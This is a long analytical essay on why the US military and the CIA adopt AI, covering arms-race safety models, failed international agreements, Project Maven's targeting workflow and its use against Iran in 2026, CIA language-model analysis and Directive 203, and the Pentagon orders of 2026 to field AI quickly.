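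With a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.8 and g = 0.5, the leader's safety level is about 0.54, up from 0.25. The follower now gains from the leader's mistakes and has less reason to cut corners to get ahead, so the leader can be more careful. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers benefit from safety for a different reason. Outsiders may discover that a developer skipped its precautions, and the developer then earns nothing.

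Both versions depend on failures being discovered, and in peacetime they may not be. US submarines went to war in December 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the navy had never given a realistic test with a live warhead, partly because torpedoes were expensive. It ran too deep, and it often exploded early or not at all. The office responsible for it spent months blaming the crews, and the navy did not fix the last of the main faults until late 1943. Competition did eventually penalize the lack of testing, but only after the fighting had started, and the crews suffered the consequences.

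Military AI has the same problem. A government that fields an untested system gets credit for speed at once and may not discover the harm for years. Rivals can't tell a tested system from an untested one either, so careful testing does little to deter them. The pressure to deploy early is therefore probably strongest in peacetime, and for systems whose mistakes are hard to see. For example, people would notice a drone crash but may never notice that a summary left out the one important report.

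### What states have tried to agree

A shared rule could ease this pressure, since each side would lose less by taking its time. The two main efforts so far have not produced a binding rule.

The first is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" at The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed a "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Just Security reports that China objected mainly to wording about human involvement in decisions on nuclear weapons.

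The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The legally non-binding principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, robust testing, and training for operators. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsers, still without the United States or China. It was the first REAIM document to have neither country's support, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and nobody has announced a fourth summit.

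The second effort is a set of UN talks in Geneva about autonomous weapons, held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

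The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any country that objected this time could block a binding text in 2028.

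## Why the US military wants AI in targeting

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began on 26 April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to deal with a backlog of drone video, a problem that had little to do with China. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never viewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

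Work's memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), first assigned the team to field software that would find and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against Islamic State, and to fit it into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, said adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the team, started with 38 classes of object. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

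Rivalry with other powers was already a background concern. Work wrote that the Pentagon needed AI to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", a phrase that fits rival states better than Islamic State. Cukor said "We are in an AI arms race", but he was talking mainly about internet companies. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon.

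The project moved towards targeting anyway. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, describes Cukor as an officer who had long wanted to tie intelligence more closely to operations. He found allies in the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, and shifted money and effort from intelligence analysis to the corps's artillery. Some intelligence officials resented this. Google, an early partner, had left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

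### From sensor to strike

The Maven Smart System now supports the whole targeting cycle. The Pentagon has not published exactly which model does what, so this account of what each kind of software does is partly inferred from demonstrations and officials' descriptions.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, radar echoes, radio signals, human reports | Pictures, recordings and text, with times and places | Mostly ordinary software |
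| Detection | Satellite pictures and drone video | Boxes around objects, each with a label | Computer vision (a classifier) |
| Combination | Detections, intercepted signals, databases, positions of friendly forces | One shared map | Ordinary data software; a language model can search and summarise text |
| Nomination and ranking | The map, the commander's aims, lists of places not to strike | Proposed targets in order of importance | Filters and scores, probably with a language model for some tasks |
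| Weapon matching | The target, available aircraft and missiles, fuel, distance | Ranked options for an attack | A recommendation algorithm |
| Approval | The proposal and legal advice | Yes or no | None: a person decides |
| Strike | The order and coordinates | An attack | Ordinary software sends the order |
| Damage assessment | New pictures and reports | An estimate of the damage and a new target list | Computer vision for pictures, a language model for reports |

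Suppose US officers want to destroy an enemy missile launcher mounted on a truck and parked under some trees. Their picture of it may be six hours old, and the crew may have driven off since. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 sources in 2024, CSIS reports, and any of them can be out of date. Maps can also be out of date. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a preliminary US finding that intelligence maps did not show that a former military building had become a school, which a US missile then hit.

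The detector works much like a classifier that sorts tanks from trucks, except that it checks every part of a large picture. Suppose it searches a region with 20 launchers and 50,000 ordinary trucks, finds 90% of the launchers, and mistakes one truck in 200 for a launcher. It would draw 18 boxes around launchers and 250 around trucks, so only about one box in fifteen would contain a launcher. Analysts therefore have to check the labels. Error rates can also rise when conditions change. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

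Next, the software has to match reports about the same object. A radio intercept, a satellite picture and an informant's tip may all concern one launcher. But if the informant was passing on what someone else saw in the picture, only two of the three sources are independent, and the evidence looks stronger than it is.

When officers ask a language model for a list of targets, it can leave out an analyst's doubts. "Possible launcher, seen once" may become "launcher" in a summary, and later readers see only the summary. To rank the targets, someone also has to judge how much a radar station matters to the war compared with a general, and scores such as 87 and 74 make that judgement look like a measurement.

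To choose a weapon, the software compares the nearby options by time to strike, distance and fuel. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, also lists estimates of collateral damage among the tasks that AI can support. If families have fled to a farm near the target and the population data don't include them, the estimate will be too low even if the calculation is correct.

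Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. But the approving officer sees a symbol on a map, a label and some options. If a doubt about the target was left out at an earlier step, the officer has to search for it.

Errors in the last step can carry over into the next round of targeting. During the Kosovo war in 1999, Serbian troops set out dummy tanks, and NATO pilots bombed some of them. A system that counts a burnt dummy as a destroyed launcher will take the real one off the next target list. A system that misses real damage will propose a second strike on a wreck, perhaps after rescuers have arrived.

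Maven also prevents some errors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. They could mistype a coordinate during each transfer.

### Five motives

The volume of data is the oldest motive and still the best one. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's pictures. Cukor said that before Maven, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Officials now estimate that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Critics of an imperfect detector should compare it with the alternative, which is often that nobody examines the data.

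Commanders stress speed as the motive for using AI in targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI tools can cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. This is a real advantage against a launcher, because its crew could leave within minutes. It matters much less against a factory, which will still be there next week. If software saves an officer three hours on the factory, the officer could use that time to confirm that the site is still a factory, but a commander who wants more targets will probably want the officer to move on to the next target.

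The third motive is to do the work with fewer people. According to Probasco's study, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven in the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the performance of the cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. A smaller headquarters is cheaper and harder for an enemy to find and bomb.

That hundredfold saving comes from comparing exercises with a war. The soldiers at Scarlet Dragon fired at practice targets, with company engineers on hand to fix the software, and Probasco published no error rates for either cell. She did find that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, as users who understand a system should. They may have less chance to do this at the pace the army wants. Its leaders hoped Maven would help a unit make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, which would give each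 member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per decision.

Jamming is mainly a reason to put AI in drones. A remote pilot loses control of a drone when an enemy jams the radio link, but a drone that can recognise its target by itself can carry on. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the company Anduril builds drones that can navigate hostile environments and potentially strike targets with little or no human involvement. Maven, by contrast, depends heavily on communications because it needs a flow of data from distant sensors. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials want to put computing power in containers near the troops. That would let some of the software keep running if the enemy cut the link to a data centre, but the troops would have older data.

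The last motive is a possible war with China. Cukor had worked on the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon designed with China and Russia in mind. China has enough ships, aircraft and missile batteries to justify 1,000 decisions an hour, which Islamic State did not. Such a war would also test Maven in ways that Iran could not, because China is far better able to jam Maven's sensors and feed it false data.

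In a long war, supply may be a bigger problem than finding targets. Stanley said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was already "really good" at tactical uses of AI, but not at tracing its supply chains to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. An army that finds targets faster also runs out of missiles sooner, unless factories keep up. This is partly why the Pentagon is extending Maven to logistics and munitions planning, as Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* describes.

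### The models that ran in Iran

The United States used Maven on its largest scale yet in Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven ran computer vision alongside at least one language model, Anthropic's Claude. Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but Central Command still used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026).

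Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One argued that Claude was an add-on that helped other parts of the system work together and did not recommend targets directly. Both can be right, because the first account is about Maven as a whole. But a model can influence which targets are chosen just by summarising the evidence for them.

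Grok's role is less clear. In June 2026 the US government asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit by the civil rights organisation NAACP over gas turbines that power xAI's data centres. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quoted a declaration by Stanley that Grok, through Maven, had "enabled" US forces to use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. CSIS, however, wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had so far powered Maven's language-model functions, and that it was unclear which other companies' models would be added. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor".

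Grok may have played a small part in those four days, in which case "enabled" overstates its role, and the government had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable. The confusion makes the system harder to understand, because an investigator trying to trace a bad target to a model's mistake would first have to establish which model was running.

### What the Iran figures count

American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than 2,000 in the first four days and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Cooper called the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS said the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the 2003 assault was about half the size, the military could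 already manage more than a tenth before Maven. The tenfold figure might make more sense per member of staff. An anonymous official at the NGA told Manson that language models had increased speed another fivefold, but nobody has published the measurements behind that figure.

The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft, missiles and bases are within reach, and on how well the enemy can shoot back. Manson herself, in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, said that the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI. The pace of the campaign supports her caution, since it averaged about 340 targets a day over the 38 days, a third of the first day's total. If finding targets had been the main limit, the pace should have increased as staff got used to the software. It seems more likely that planners began with a long list drawn up before the war, as the military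 normally does, and that Maven helped them get through it and add to it.

AI may have done more to keep the target list from running out. On 11 March, when US forces had hit about 5,500 targets, Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". They went on to hit another 7,500. Trump may have been wrong, but when nominating a target takes less work, it is also easier to keep adding places that nobody would have thought worth the effort before.

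The use of language models rose even more sharply. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Maven's users went through about 20 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, on one peak day, roughly 45 times the previous peak. If Maven had about 80,000 users at the time, as CSIS estimated, that averages 250,000 tokens each, which Breaking Defense gives as a day's use by one heavy paying customer. An AI agent may run the same report through a model many times during a task, so the total is a better guide to the Pentagon's computing needs than to how much anyone learned. Stanley said in May that his biggest fear was "really not the adversary" but whether computing capacity could keep up with demand.

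All these figures measure output. The total of 13,000 strikes doesn't show how many hit what the officers thought they were hitting, or how many of those targets were worth striking. The White House said that all were legitimate military targets, including more than 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defence targets. Planners assigned those categories, and they may have assigned one to the school too.

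The US military has overestimated the results of computer-aided targeting before. During the Vietnam War, the air force dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and used computers to direct bombers at trucks the sensors detected. Around 1970, the air force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in a year than American officials believed North Vietnam had.

There is better evidence that the strikes on Iran did something useful. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 10 March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% since the start of the war and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. Commanders would care about these results, but they don't show how much was due to AI, since Iran might also have been saving missiles, and a slower campaign against the same launchers might have achieved much of the same drop. They also don't show whether the campaign served its larger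 purpose. Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, described the campaign as operationally excellent but lacking a mechanism that connected the targets to the aims of the war.

To judge Maven properly, the Pentagon would need to compare errors with and without it, at the same pace and on similar targets. The Pentagon may not have those figures. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not set concrete goals for the wider command network that Maven now supports, and so could not track progress.

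## Why the CIA wants AI in intelligence analysis

The CIA wants language models to help its analysts, and its leaders have become more willing to take risks to get them. The agency wants this help even though its analysts often have less to check against than a targeting officer, who can go back to the picture if a label on the map seems wrong. Many of the analysts' questions concern plans that exist only in foreign leaders' heads.

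### From 137 pilot projects to AI "co-workers"

In September 2017, Dawn Meyerriecks, then the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told a conference that the agency had 137 pilot projects directly related to AI (*What the CIA's Tech Director Wants from AI*, Nextgov, 2017). Some tagged objects in video, and others tried to predict events such as North Korean launches. Meyerriecks was less worried about Russia or China than about the president's daily intelligence briefing, whose writers need very good evidence for their conclusions. She said they could not advise leaders "based on a process that no one understands", but she was sure that the AI community would solve this problem.

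The CIA announced a language model for analysts in 2023. Martin and Manson (2023), in *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China*, reported that it would search open-source material, which anyone can find or buy, and that all 18 US intelligence agencies would get it. By May 2024, thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool of this kind, according to Fortune (2024). Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer, thought people should treat such models like a "crazy, drunk friend", who may have a brilliant idea but also makes things up.

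The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave the fullest public account of the programme in April 2026. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Ellis said that AI "co-workers" would be in every platform analysts use within a couple of years. Within a decade, he said, officers would manage teams of AI agents, and the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026).

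Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and some news coverage made the claim stronger. Defense One wrote only that AI had generated the report. Politico called the report "autonomous" in an article reposted as Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said that no person had taken part. The CIA has not disclosed the report's subject or whether anyone read it before it went out.

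Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations. If that is right, the achievement may be smaller than it sounds. That directorate runs the CIA's spies, and its reports mostly pass on what a source said, while a separate directorate writes the assessments that go to the president. Putting a source's account into a standard format is much easier to automate than judging whether the source is right.

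It may not have been the first such product in US intelligence either. In 2025 Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said that his agency was already sending out products made on a standard template without human involvement. Automation suits the analysis of satellite pictures better than the analysis of foreign leaders' intentions. If software counts the ships in a harbour, a person can recount them in the same picture, and the agency can measure how often the counts agree.

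John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, was bolder than Meyerriecks had been. In June 2026 he said that the agency would take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course along the way, because nobody could offer a risk-free approach to new technology. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* describes the reorganisation he announced:

- The Directorate of Digital Innovation became the Directorate of Mission Systems. It gave up offensive hacking and open-source work to concentrate on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure.
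- The Center for Cyber Intelligence took over offensive hacking and became a mission centre, a higher rank in the agency.
- A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact.
- Under buying rules announced in February, the CIA aims to complete most purchases of commercial technology within six months. It had made nearly 400 by the end of June, or almost three a day, though presumably not all for AI.

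People can correct mistakes only if they notice them. Someone using a hacking tool will usually see it fail, but an analyst may never find out that their software overlooked an important report.

### Four motives

Officials most often cite the volume of material. Randy Nixon, who ran the CIA's open-source division in 2023, said his staff had to find "the needles in the needle field". He told Martin and Manson that the agency collected so much that its customers could sometimes find it unusable. More staff would help, but public text, video and commercial data grow much faster than any agency can hire.

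Translation is probably the easiest motive to justify. On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic, one of which said that the next day was "zero hour", but nobody translated them until 12 September. Software could have given an analyst a translation within seconds, though the messages were probably too vague to prevent the attacks. An analyst who can't read Arabic can't spot a bad translation, so the CIA still needs linguists for important passages.

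Counter-intelligence is the work of catching foreign spies and protecting one's own. In 2018 Meyerriecks said that about 30 countries had such good electronic surveillance that they no longer bothered to have people follow CIA officers. Software can compare years of border, phone and camera records and pick out a traveller whose story doesn't match them. The CIA has good reason to use these methods on foreign spies, and to learn what traces its own officers leave in such records. It also has to deal with swindlers who sell false secrets and can now forge a convincing document in minutes with a language model.

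The last motive is China. According to Simple News Channel, Ellis said that "five to ten years ago, China was nowhere near America" in technological innovation, but that this was no longer true. The CIA therefore has to both track adversaries' AI and use AI in its own work, which its chief AI officer listed as separate parts of the agency's strategy on its podcast, *The Langley Files*. The CIA has long tracked foreign AI. According to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), it once noted that the Soviets were using machine learning to judge the severity of burns. Ellis said the agency had recently doubled its reporting on foreign technology.

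China's progress in AI is a strong reason to track it, but a weaker reason to rush a language model into the CIA's own assessments. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the winner takes the prize, so a small lead leaves little room for caution. Analysis is mostly different, because American summaries don't become less accurate when Chinese analysts get a better summarising tool. Speed matters when a warning has to arrive before an attack, or when the two sides are negotiating, but many assessments can wait a day for someone to check them. The volume of material and the need to translate it would justify most of the programme even if China had no AI.

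### One analyst and 500 reports

Suppose an analyst has 500 reports from the past six months and asks a language model to summarise the evidence on whether a hostile country will test a new missile by the end of May. The CIA has not published how its tools work, but commercial systems for this job generally follow the same steps.

At 600 words each, the reports come to 300,000 words. Some models can take in that much at once, but many systems first search for the most useful passages, a step called retrieval. The search software turns each passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the analyst's question, and then scores each passage by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

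similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the list for the question and b the list for the passage. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The question becomes (0.9, 0.1), a report about rocket fuel becomes (0.8, 0.3), and a report that a canteen near the test site has ordered food for 300 extra people becomes (0.1, 0.9). The fuel report scores 0.97 and the canteen report 0.22.

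If the software passes on only the 50 passages it ranks highest, the model never receives the canteen report, which an experienced analyst might consider the best clue. The summary wouldn't show that the report was missing. The analyst could search again for food deliveries or hotel bookings, but only after thinking of them. The software also can't find a report in a database it has no access to, which is one reason Ratcliffe's "data sprint" to standardise the agency's files matters.

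Next, the model writes a draft. Three of the passages mention a test in May. One comes from a CIA source who heard about it from a colonel, one from an allied intelligence service and one from a local newspaper. The draft refers to "three sources", but the ally and the newspaper got the story from the same colonel.

The mistake makes a large difference. Suppose the analyst initially put the chance of a test at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and such a report is three times as likely if a test is coming as if it isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three. Three of them would raise the odds to 27 to 4, a probability of 87%, while a single report raises them only to 3 to 4, or 43%.

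People made this kind of mistake long before language models. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies said that the country had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim rested almost entirely on one Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A model could detect that reports share a source if someone asked it to trace where each one came from. It could also hide the shared source, because summaries tend to leave out the phrase that reveals it.

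The draft may also contain details found in none of the reports, since a language model produces likely words whether or not the facts support them. If the colonel said "late spring", the draft might say "mid-May". Citations are the main protection against this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, requires them in finished analysis under its Directive 206. According to Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, analysts have to cite "the most original source" that has the information in usable form. An analyst who followed that rule would have a good chance of tracing all three stories back to the colonel.

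An analyst who checks every citation in the draft still saves a lot of time. If there are 60 citations and each takes five minutes to check, the work takes five hours. Reading all 500 reports at three minutes each would take 25. But checking citations only finds mistakes in what the draft includes, so it wouldn't show the analyst that the canteen report was left out.

### Directive 203 and the wording of confidence

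The last step is to choose words for the uncertainty. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, contains the rules. The agencies first adopted such standards in 2007, after the failures over Iraq and the attacks of September 2001. An analyst who gives a likelihood has to use one of two sets of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
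|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, counting the colonel three times turns an "unlikely" missile test into a "very likely" one.

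The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but should have low confidence in any probability for the missile test if the only source is one colonel. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

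A language model can easily learn to follow that rule, but it may write "likely" because the word suits the surrounding text, without having estimated a probability. Analysts could check this by collecting a few hundred of the model's past judgements and counting how many of the events it called "likely" took place. If the share is between 55% and 80%, the model is using the word correctly. The CIA has not published such a check for its models.

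The other standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and say whether a judgement has changed since the last report. One standard is accuracy, but reviewers usually can't assess it until events have shown whether the analyst was right, so they depend heavily on what they can see in the report.

Checking drafts against these standards worked better when people wrote every draft, because a paragraph on alternative explanations was some evidence that the analyst had thought about them. A model can add such a paragraph to any draft in seconds. Ellis wants the AI co-workers to do this checking, which should catch missing citations and muddled wording. This checking could also lead to reports that have all the required parts but reach a wrong conclusion.

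ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes staff responsible for any analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject what the software recommends. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. An official who saw such a label would know that a model had been involved, but not whether it had corrected the grammar or chosen which 50 passages the analyst read.

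### What analysts can delegate

The profession is debating this in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. In the September 2026 issue, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warned in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without radical change the intelligence agencies might become obsolete before they noticed. Since the first spy satellites, machines have done much of what Martin, in the same issue, calls sensing. The harder question is how much of the sense-making an analyst can pass on to a model.

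In *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI*, Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the National Intelligence University, would give AI only the early stages of analysis. She thinks it is well suited to translation and to filtering large datasets, but is much more worried about using it to form hypotheses or weigh competing interpretations. A framing suggested by AI influences the answer before the analyst has started, and a busy analyst may accept a fluent draft too readily. She also fears that junior analysts will have fewer of the arguments with mentors that teach them judgement, and that everyone's conclusions will drift towards the most conventional reading.

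These worries are plausible, but Pfaff's article is a short research note with no measurements of analysts at work. She suggests practical remedies, such as having analysts mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used. Agencies would require formal dissent, train staff in AI's weaknesses, and keep logs so that investigators could trace a bad judgement to its origin. She also recommends using several models at once, but this would help less if the models had learned from much the same text and so made the same mistakes.

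Other articles in the journal disagree about how quickly to adopt AI. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by a self-described sceptic, called the drive to put generative AI into the most sensitive systems "irresponsible, at best". It said that the models were brittle and untested, that even their designers could not fully explain them, and that an agency dependent on AI would be vulnerable. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposed teams of people and machines that would collect, analyse and disseminate intelligence simultaneously. That would suit a fast-moving crisis, but it would remove the pause in which an editor now asks where the three sources came from.

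A task is a good candidate for delegation to AI if a person can check the result with much less effort than doing the work. Sorting reports by topic meets this test, and so does comparing a draft with the table of probability terms. Judging a foreign leader's intentions mostly does not, because the only way to check the judgement is to go through the evidence again. A model might still make that judgement better than the analyst. If past results showed that it did, refusing to use it would be hard to defend, but the agency would need those results first.

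Pfaff's argument that AI cannot think is already dated. She noted that a language model, if asked, will write that it can't generate new knowledge. But a model's output about itself is poor evidence, and AI has produced new results in mathematics. Mathematics is unusually easy to check because a computer can verify a proof step by step. Nobody can check an assessment of a foreign leader's intentions that way, so success with proofs is little reason to trust a model with one.

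## Orders to deploy quickly and contracts with AI companies

John Ratcliffe wants the CIA to take "smart risks" with AI. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the Pentagon in a six-page memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department of War (2026) issued the memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, on 9 January.

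### The January strategy

Hegseth described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concluded that "speed wins". His main orders were:

- CDAO must arrange with suppliers to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when they choose a model.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
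- Within 180 days, or by 8 July, officials must put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.
- Seven projects must give users a first demonstration within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The board could waive many of the detailed rules on testing, because most of them are the Pentagon's own rules rather than statutes passed by Congress. In principle, it could also waive the directive on autonomous weapons. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. He assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up the board. Michael also oversees CDAO, so he both controls the waivers and is responsible for fielding AI quickly.

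Hegseth didn't define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. In a bureaucracy it can also mean agreement among offices on a plan, which would also fit the surrounding paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates. The first meaning seems more likely in a memo about AI. In either case, Hegseth was telling his staff to go ahead before they had resolved all their doubts.

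### How to compare the two risks

His claim is a comparison, so it should be possible to write down what would make it true. Suppose a new model is ready and the Pentagon can field it now or test it for a few more months. Let v be the average benefit of using the new model once instead of whatever people use today. Let q be the chance, per use, of a serious failure that the extra testing would have prevented, and h the harm from such a failure, in the same units as v. Fielding now is better if

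v > q × h

The length of the delay drops out. A longer wait means more lost benefits, but also more avoided failures, in the same proportion.

For office work, deploying a model quickly is often worthwhile even if it makes some mistakes. If a model saves ten minutes on each memo, and one memo in 200 contains a mistake that takes five hours to fix, the fixes take an average of 1.5 minutes per memo. Suppose instead that a targeting tool saves an officer 20 minutes per target, but one use in 2,000 leads to a strike on the wrong building that testing would have prevented. Over 2,000 uses, the tool saves about 670 hours, or roughly four months of one officer's work, and leads to one such strike. Hardly anyone would accept that strike just to save the officer's time. But quick deployment could be justified if the 20 minutes sometimes allow a crew to destroy a launcher before it fires on a barracks,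 because the tool would then also save soldiers' lives.

Hegseth could therefore be right about some uses and wrong about others, but he made a single comparison for all of them. To compare them properly, the Pentagon would need to estimate v, q and h for each use. It would also need to know how good its tests are, because waiting for a test that wouldn't find the fault achieves nothing. Finally, it would need to know whether failures would happen one at a time or together, because if every command uses the same model, a single fault could appear in all of them on the same day.

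The 30-day rule also changes what v means. By 2026 the alternative to the newest model is usually the previous one, which may have been the best in the world three months earlier. For summarising reports, the difference between the two may be small, so waiting does little harm. The difference can be much larger for hacking, where a new model can find flaws that its predecessor missed.

Hegseth ordered CDAO to measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use the systems, and the systems' "mission impact". He said future funding would depend mainly on use and impact. Mission impact could include mistakes, but he did not order anyone to count them, so the Pentagon will probably learn more about v than about q.

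### What the president ordered in June

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration and has four "pillars". Adoption means making the most advanced models widely available "without delay", and adaptation means using commercial or open-source technology where possible. Assurance covers reliability, testing and control. Accountability means commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use and civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy organisation, criticised the accountability pillar in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), writing that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

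Most of the orders had one of two deadlines:

| Deadline | Orders |
|---|---|
| 90 days (3 September 2026) | Update the directive on autonomous weapons; issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems; issue a classified annex; plan for more computing power and an AI test range |
| 120 days (3 October 2026) | Change buying procedures so that new models arrive quickly from several suppliers; create a training curriculum for staff; write a strategy for managing AI risks; submit standard testing methods for review |

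The standard testing methods were due almost nine months after Hegseth told CDAO to arrange for 30-day fielding. The Pentagon already had ways to test AI, but the government set a deadline for fielding models before it had a common method for deciding whether they worked. The test range also depends on funding from Congress.

The assurance pillar is stricter than the January memo. Agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which for a vehicle detector trained in the desert could mean working in snow. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Five months earlier, Hegseth had told the Pentagon to tolerate imperfect alignment. The president's memorandum sets no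 numerical thresholds, so an agency could satisfy both orders by deciding that its system was steerable enough.

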